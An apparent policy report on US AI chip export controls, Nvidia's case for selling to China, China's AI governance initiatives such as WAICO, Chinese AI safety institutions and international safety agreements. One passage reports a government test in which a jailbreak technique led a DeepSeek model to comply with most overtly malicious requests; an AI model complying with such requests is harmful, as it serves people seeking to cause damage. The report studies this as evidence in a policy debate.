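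This explanation is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because supporters can count a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that they leak. The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a partial test. If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen as Chinese companies lose their rented chips. But they may not lose them all. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire predicts that they will move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia, where the rule doesn't apply.

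Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it competes with Chinese developers. It hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and action against distillation would directly protect its products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. McGuire and the Select Committee do not sell AI models and reach similar conclusions about chips, so the case does not depend on Anthropic's claims alone. However, Anthropic's account of how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation needs independent evidence.

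### Buying time for safety

Amodei also argues for the controls on safety grounds. If the United States and China are level, each has strong reasons to keep developing AI whatever the risks. When someone proposes safety rules in Washington, others reply that China will jump ahead, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this reply is "absolutely correct". Congress can pass one law that binds all American companies, but no authority can impose rules on both countries. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

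A country can gain such a lead by developing AI faster or by slowing its rival. Developing AI faster leaves less time for caution, whereas export controls widen the gap without rushing developers at home. Amodei presented this as his best guess and said it might prove futile.

Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Its 2026 essay cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

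Anthropic is the main proponent of the safety argument. Feith, McGuire and the Select Committee base their case on national power, and Feith assures Congress that chip controls are compatible with light regulation of AI at home. Many of the people working to build the US lead therefore have no plan to use it to slow AI development.

### Would the lead go to caution?

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei began calling for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

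He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could therefore shrink that lead by a quarter to a half if Chinese developers did not wait too. The actual loss should be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime, but it would recur with each new generation of models. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that if Anthropic is right about the danger, the United States can safely slow down only if it slows China as well. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from 6 to 12 times China's total.

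So far the American government has shown little interest in using its lead this way. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, President Trump says the United States is ahead and opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI* reports that he has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

Competition among American developers is a further obstacle. Amodei writes that the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that pauses loses ground first to its American rivals, however far behind China is. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,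 and pushing others to race too. Amodei proposes legislation to bind every American developer, but Congress has yet to pass it. Without such a law, a longer lead over China makes it less risky for American companies to slow down but gives each of them little reason to do so.

Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer, and warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. But Anthropic expects Beijing to engage more productively when the United States is well ahead.

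### Does the argument need a short decisive period?

Anthropic said in its 2025 submission that the window for export controls was "now—not later". The company expected powerful AI by 2027 and thought that the first nation to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He called that span "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

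On this timetable, drawbacks that appear in the 2030s, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, matter little, but they matter a great deal if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, as Ding expects. Ding also mocks the forecasts for slipping from 2026 to 2028, which is a little unfair because Anthropic's essay describes a 2028 in which such systems have already arrived. Early arrival has become more likely since he wrote in May 2026. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and Rhodium thinks that AI able to build its successors without human help may be near.

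The early arrival of advanced AI would not by itself make the period decisive. Rhodium leaves open whether self-improving AI would prevent rivals from catching up with the leader or have its effects gradually. Anthropic has also softened its position. Its 2026 essay rejects a race with a finish line and describes a continuing contest, which fits poorly with the decisive advantage it wrote about a year earlier.

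McGuire's version of the argument depends on China remaining unable to make or buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. It does not depend on a short window. He expects China's compute shortage to worsen in 2028 and 2029, because demand is growing faster than Chinese factories can expand.

### Would denial provoke China?

If Beijing believes the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, it has a reason to act first, and could sabotage data centres or attack Taiwan. Denying China chips also means it would lose less of its own supply if a war stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues more generally that economic dependence gives China more to lose by invading Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei has not explained how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

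Anthropic replies that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression. This may be true once the lead exists, but Beijing would have the most to gain from acting before then. Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips, defend one another and admit any country that meets their standards. China could in theory join, but it would have to give up AI-powered repression, which would mean changing how it governs.

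Chip controls do not restrict most trade with China, so China would still depend on foreign trade and investment, and would put both at risk by invading Taiwan. McFaul opposes a complete break with the Chinese economy, but he also favours limits on sensitive technology.

Beijing has retaliated economically, with some success. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts how Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down. According to Feith, the administration also shelved its rule on affiliates of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Economic pressure on Washington looks like a more immediate threat to the controls than war. But this is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it thought the United States was months away from self-improving AI.

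## The case for selling American chips to China

People who favour selling chips to China also want the United States to lead in AI, but they expect the lead to last longer if Chinese companies keep buying American hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued this for years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Huang and President Trump discussed the H200 more than a dozen times before Trump allowed its sale in December 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said a month later that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

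In a statement to House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang accepted that national security must set the limits on chip sales. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* prints the statement in full.

Supporters of sales often combine four arguments. They say that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software stay dependent on it, that sales pay for American research, and that a ban gives Huawei a home market free of American competition. They conclude that the United States can gain all three benefits and still keep its lead by selling chips a generation behind its best. These arguments depend on different facts, so some may be right and others wrong.

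### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia stands to make a lot of money from looser rules. The H20 ban of April 2025 led it to write off $4.5 billion of unsold chips, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In May 2025, Huang estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, about a tenth of Nvidia's current annualized revenue.

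*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia earns more from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

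Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, refused to attend a meeting with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in December 2025 because he did not consider him an objective source on chip sales (The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025)). Huang's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false, and some people who do not sell chips agree with parts of his case. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who works on technology policy, said that blocking the H20 could cede ground to Chinese companies, though he was also uneasy about China getting chips so close to the frontier, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

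### Does dependence give leverage?

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform Nvidia built for its own hardware. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its code, and its engineers have to learn new tools. A widely used platform also improves faster, because more people find its faults and share code for it. According to Lutnick, Huang told Trump that Chinese developers who got used to domestic technology would gain expertise that could eventually challenge American leadership. If they worked on American systems, the United States would keep some leverage over them.

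Huang applies the same reasoning to the rest of the world. He told the House committees that when American technology is the global standard, the US government has more power to decide who can use the most advanced systems. He compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead to China.

This leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to cut off supply. Even then, China would keep the chips it had already bought, so a cutoff would hurt gradually, as those chips aged and demand grew. The threat of a cutoff also weakens China's dependence on American chips by giving Chinese companies a reason to prepare a substitute. Washington showed them how suddenly they could lose their supplier when it stopped sales of the H20 for three months in 2025.

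Supporters can reply that China's dependence on American chips is useful even if it is never used as a threat, because an engineer who works with Nvidia's tools is not improving Huawei's. The size of this benefit depends on how hard it is to switch. SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* quotes Huang as saying in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. He blames the controls, but if so many customers could leave in that time, Nvidia's software did not make switching very hard.

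Chinese companies still depend on American chips. Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Rented chips give the United States more leverage than sold ones, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer at once. If leverage were the main aim, Washington would do better to permit rental and forbid sales. In November 2026 it instead restricted rental and left its policy on H200 sales in place.

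### A protected market for Huawei

Part of Huang's argument is that Huawei gains scale if Nvidia cannot sell in China, because it wins customers who would have preferred Nvidia's chips. Their orders pay for Huawei's next designs, and their complaints help it improve its software. Huawei could later use that experience to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang said in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

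Concern about Huawei's claimed progress reportedly influenced Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China cited media reports of this influence. Moolenaar argued that Huawei owed its progress to a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories.

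Nvidia's sales to China take business from Huawei if Huawei lacks customers. But the argument for selling is weaker if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, because American chips then add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei. The shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines suggest that production has limited Huawei more than demand has so far. The case for sales would then have to rest on the longer term, when Huawei may have enough factories to serve the whole market.

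Beijing may also protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does. In 2026, the Chinese government restricted some H200 sales, according to an Nvidia filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had supported sales as a way to take market share from Huawei. Within days of the H200 decision, he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

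Huang's answer, given in December 2025, is that China would not accept degraded chips, so the United States should sell it the most competitive ones it could. This reasonably explains weak demand for the H20, but it explains less well why Beijing also restricts the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). If even the H200 is not attractive enough, Huang's reasoning leads to selling Blackwell chips, the next generation. Nvidia asked for permission to do so, and the administration refused. Still, the Chinese market was not completely closed, since Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of sales there in a single quarter.

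### Do sales pay for American research?

A company spends billions of dollars designing a new chip before it sells any. Each sale helps cover that cost, so a company shut out of a large market may have less to spend on its next design. Huang usually makes a broader claim. He said in 2025 that access to China would "bring home tax revenues to United States, create jobs, sustain the industry."

Nvidia's accounts give little support to the idea that its research depends on sales to China, because the company could pay for much more research than it does without them. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported operating expenses of $5.8 billion, which include research, and a net profit of $31.9 billion. It returned $37 billion to shareholders over nine months. A year later its quarterly profit had doubled to $65.3 billion.

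The argument is stronger for companies that depend more on Chinese customers, such as makers of chipmaking equipment. Sales also bring the US government some money directly. If all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter were of H200 chips, its 25 per cent payment to the government would be about $600 million.

The revenue argument also depends on sales to China adding to total sales. When chips are scarce, selling to a Chinese customer leaves fewer for other buyers. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its cloud GPUs were "sold out". In November 2026 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the new rule on remote access would not reduce total revenue, because so many customers were waiting for advanced chips. If she is right, losing Chinese customers costs Nvidia little for now, and Huang's argument about jobs and taxes is much weaker.

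One possible reply is that the H200 is an older chip and American companies mostly want newer ones. The supply conditions in the H200 rule are also meant to put American customers first. But new and old AI chips both use high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it.

Nvidia says it has always supported first access for American and allied customers, yet it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers that priority by law.

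### Selling chips a generation behind

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the reasoning behind the Trump administration's policy a month before the H200 decision. He called Blackwell the "crown jewel", but said the United States could sell it to China once Nvidia had chips two to four steps better. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments* reports that he thought this might take 12 or 24 months. The H200 already meets this condition, since it is two generations behind Nvidia's latest Rubin chips.

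To bring the benefits supporters claim, a chip sold to China must be better than Huawei's best, or Chinese companies have no reason to buy it, and clearly worse than the chips American companies use. The H200 meets both conditions, with about twice the computing speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 and less than a third that of Nvidia's B300. Moolenaar accepts a version of this idea, but the H200 far exceeds the 110 per cent limit in his SCALE Act.

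This policy's weakness is that buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Three and a half H200s have roughly the computing speed of one B300, although they use more electricity and take more work to connect. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the B30A, as half of a B300. The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* points out that Chinese companies could buy two, since each is half the price. Selling China slower chips therefore protects the American lead only if Washington also limits how many are sold. Huang seems to concede this in his principle that America should have a larger number of advanced chips than any other country.

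Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Chris McGuire calculated that three million H200s would put China years ahead of its own factories' output, and full approval would have exceeded that number. The policy's effect therefore depended far more on how many licences BIS granted than on the age of the chip.

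### Why the administration restricted rental

The Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026 and restricted remote access in November. The two decisions are compatible, since limiting China to buying older chips makes little sense if Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia without a licence. BIS gave a similar reason for the November rule, saying that renting abroad should not be a way round existing restrictions (Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the older chips needed no further limits.

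This does not explain why BIS took so long. Officials had disagreed for months over how firmly to act against companies suspected of diverting chips. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cites an Axios report that Trump authorised a crackdown in early November, for the third time that year, and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. By then, the government had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

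Bessent discussed the dispute publicly on television on 13 November. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, but that Commerce "has the pen". He also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips more advanced than the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The H200 is an improved H100, so Bessent's description does not quite match the policy he later defended.

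Commerce responded in a joint statement with the Justice Department that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. A BIS spokesperson also defended the H200 licences, pointing to the extra security conditions applicants had to meet.

Trump declined to take sides. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, he described "two different views", a friendlier one and one that would risk a confrontation, and called both acceptable. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The split was therefore mainly about enforcement and relations with China. Bessent, who pushed for the tougher line on rental, also supported selling older chips.

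The House passed a bill on remote access in January. Chip rental had undermined the limits for years.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's backing. A week later the company announced that it supported writing the rental rule into law and would trust Congress and the administration to decide which chips China may buy and how many. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls this a major shift for Huang. He kept his main argument, however, telling the House committees the next day that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market".

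## China's position on controls and on global AI governance

The Chinese government rejects the assumption, shared by both American camps, that Washington should decide which chips China can have. It sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back and says every country has a right to develop AI. It wants international rules to come mainly from the United Nations and insists that AI must always stay under human control.

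Most of China's position dates from October 2023, when the United States ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and followed with a longer programme in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). President Xi repeated the main points in his first address to the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

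### The controls as containment

China's foreign and commerce ministries criticised the American rule on remote access on 17 November 2026, the day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States was overstretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries.

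US export controls can fairly be described as long-arm jurisdiction, which means applying one country's law to conduct in another. A Malaysian company, for example, may now need the US government's permission to rent out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer.

It is harder to say whether the controls amount to containment. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*) that the November rule was part of a US policy of "technological containment", driven by domestic pressure and departmental power struggles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites weapons and surveillance as its reasons, but some American supporters of the controls come close to agreeing with Chen, because they also want to deny China the technology to keep the United States ahead economically. But BIS exempted recommender systems, which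 are central to ByteDance's business, from the November rule. A government trying to suppress China's whole technology industry would probably not have done that.

Beijing has not publicly asked for more American chips. On 23 November a reporter asked Guo whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that President Trump was willing to sell. Guo said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

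Chinese companies and experts make more specific requests in private. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Asia Society, describes conversations around the Shanghai conference in which the most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted that its listing is permanent. Some contacts also hoped to order chips from TSMC again, which they thought more achievable than buying EUV machines.

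### A right to develop AI, with rules from the United Nations

In the 2023 initiative, China says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of social systems is aimed at groups of democracies, such as the coalition that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In October 2026, Guo added that every country has a right to the basic capacities it needs to develop AI independently, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak* (2026).

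A right to develop AI does not by itself oblige other countries to sell the hardware for it. Governments, including China's, commonly restrict exports with military uses. Beijing would have to show that chip controls go further than security requires, which it asserts in public statements but does not argue in detail.

In 2023, China supported discussions on creating a UN institution to govern AI. In 2025, it called the UN the "main channel" and backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN suits China's interests because China has no seat in the G7, but at the UN it can seek support from developing countries that want infrastructure and training.

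The 2025 plan caters to those countries. Most of its 13 articles concern data, computing infrastructure, industry, public services and help for poorer states. Only one is mainly about safety. In it, China calls for timely risk assessments, a testing system and the sharing of information about threats, but sets no deadlines and no limits on any model.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing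 Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)).

The 29 founding members of the AI governing body that China established include Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Venezuela, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). They also include Indonesia and Brazil, two of the five countries that BIS identified in November as having a high risk of diversion. None of the 29 is a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

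By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. The members have held a first summit in Beijing, but the organisation is still taking shape. In November, Guo described its work as practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

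When Xi announced WAICO's creation, he offered these countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also said China would set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks Beijing also wants to bring these countries onto Chinese AI systems. If so, its reasoning resembles Jensen Huang's argument about developers who get used to CUDA. Schaefer writes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by Stanford's DigiChina forum, that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success. But she finds this offer more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models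 and had no part in building the existing institutions.

Members have their own reasons to join WAICO. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO gives countries under American sanctions a forum for such complaints, but it cannot supply many chips while China is short of them.

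Founding a separate organisation is in tension with China's argument that rules belong under the UN, but Beijing says WAICO supports the UN's work. Secretary-General António Guterres supported that claim by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society concludes that China intends WAICO to compete with other institutions, but that WAICO's programme closely matches a fund the UN has proposed for AI skills, data and computing. He therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, for example as observers.

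In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips.

### AI safety inside China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, explains how to test a model. In a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90 per cent must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values".

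Chinese work on more extreme dangers is mostly voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The framework, which no law requires companies to follow, calls for closer safeguards when a "yellow line" is crossed and for suspending development or deployment when a "red line" is crossed.

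The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations, first appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Paul Triolo, who covers safety in the Asia Society collection, argues that foreign observers wasted time looking for a single Chinese equivalent of Britain's government institute for testing frontier models. Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology among research institutes, standards bodies and ministries.

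The people in this network approach safety in different ways. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats it as an engineering problem. His laboratory builds large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Zeng Yi's group at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic and existential risks. Researchers at Tsinghua University work on international standards for evaluation.

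The Shanghai laboratory has the skills to act as a national testing body but lacks the authority. Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to give it access to a model before release, or that its findings affect official approval. It also develops models that compete with those it would test.

Chinese developers generally care less about these dangers than the researchers do. Graylin reports that the developers treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators said officials understand safety mainly as security and control of information. Triolo saw more change at the same conference and thinks foreign governments should now take China's safety researchers seriously. Both accounts may be accurate, since Triolo writes mostly about institutes and Graylin about companies and officials.

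Chinese experts also differ on whether to link AI safety to chips. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that if the United States cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because developers who lack it are more likely to cut corners. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would rather discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

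### Countermeasures

China's strongest economic leverage comes from refining most of the world's supply of several minerals that the electronics and defence industries need. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, both used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. It extended the licence requirement to seven rare earth elements in April 2025.

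In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up even 0.1 per cent of their value. The measure worked much like the American foreign direct product rule, which Beijing had condemned for years as long-arm jurisdiction. China suspended it within weeks as part of a deal with Washington. The timing of China's earlier controls supports Beijing's claim that it was retaliating, but the October rule shows that Beijing does not object to extraterritorial controls on principle.

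Beijing also restricts who may buy Chinese AI companies. By May 2026 it had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The decision was a warning to other founders that moving abroad may not put their companies beyond Beijing's reach. BIS similarly applies its controls to Chinese-owned data centres wherever they are. Graylin mentions a report that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered.

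China's restrictions on foreign chips make more sense as support for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers than as retaliation. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips, and in 2026 the government restricted some purchases of Nvidia's H200. These measures cost Nvidia some sales, but they also deny Chinese developers computing power that they want.

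China's commerce ministry did not specify its countermeasures in November 2026. A trade truce between China and the United States is due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, so Beijing will soon have an occasion to use those countermeasures.

### Does "human control" commit Beijing to anything?

Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi promised at the White House in September 2026 that AI would be "always under human control". Critics object that any government can endorse such language without changing what its companies do. The phrase is also vague. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for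 domestic technology. A government could achieve some of these kinds of control through censorship alone.

At least one of China's commitments is more precise. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither side can easily check whether the other complies.

Xi's July speech also went further than his earlier ones, with what Arcesati calls his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Chinese officials and companies look to a leader's speeches for guidance, so his words may have more effect in China than a diplomat's would. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real shift, which she links to the progress of Chinese models, but leaves open whether action will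 follow.

The argument that a chip shortage makes Chinese AI less safe is a weaker reply. Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer with enough chips for training normally has enough for basic tests. Commercial pressure would also push companies to use any extra chips on stronger models first.

Open-weight models offer a better test of Beijing's intentions. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall them or ensure that users keep its safeguards. Xi nevertheless continues to encourage open source, which wins Chinese companies users around the world. If Beijing held back a popular model because of the danger of losing control over it, it would give up a real advantage for the sake of its principle. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on exports of the most advanced models.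 Arcesati says it is unclear whether the officials worry about safety or about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology.

### Governments and their critics at the United Nations

Another objection is that UN-centred governance gives governments power over their critics. In the 2023 initiative, China opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A government could invoke this against disinformation, but also against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about events the government censors. Graylin notes that sceptics worry that working with China on safety could lend legitimacy to its content rules.

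The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. Safety may therefore get less attention if governments alone decide.

China can reply that the UN did hear from these groups, and that China's own 2025 plan invites companies, researchers and think tanks to take part. Most countries have no seat in the G7. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

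But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no seat at the UN because Beijing claims the island as part of China. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data and minority languages so that it depends less on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though Beijing calls for respect for other cultures in AI.

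## The arguments for including China in safety agreements and for leaving it out

The Chinese government wants to take part wherever governments make rules for AI. Dario Amodei would rather have democracies set the terms and admit China later if it meets them. Most proposals for an international agreement fall between these positions. The choice among them depends on how China would behave as a member and how much damage it could do if left out.

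### What an agreement without China would miss

Democracies cannot prevent every AI harm by regulating themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways the harm crosses borders. People can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, or download it if the developer publishes its parameters. Thieves can copy a closed model. A group could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon in one country and release it in another. Running a finished model also takes much less compute than training it, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous open-weight model, people in every G7 country can download it, whatever the G7 has agreed.

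An agreement that leaves out China, the second AI power, also leaves its race with the United States in place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several parties can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for all of them. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would have a similar weakness, because it would leave out 35 of those countries. But few of the projects can afford to train a frontier model, and the strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese.

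Contact may also prevent mistakes about what the other side is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead, or that the other was about to pull ahead, and in a crisis either belief could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race will start one. China's published plans mostly concern infrastructure and industry, which fits their doubt, although a government that was racing might not announce it.

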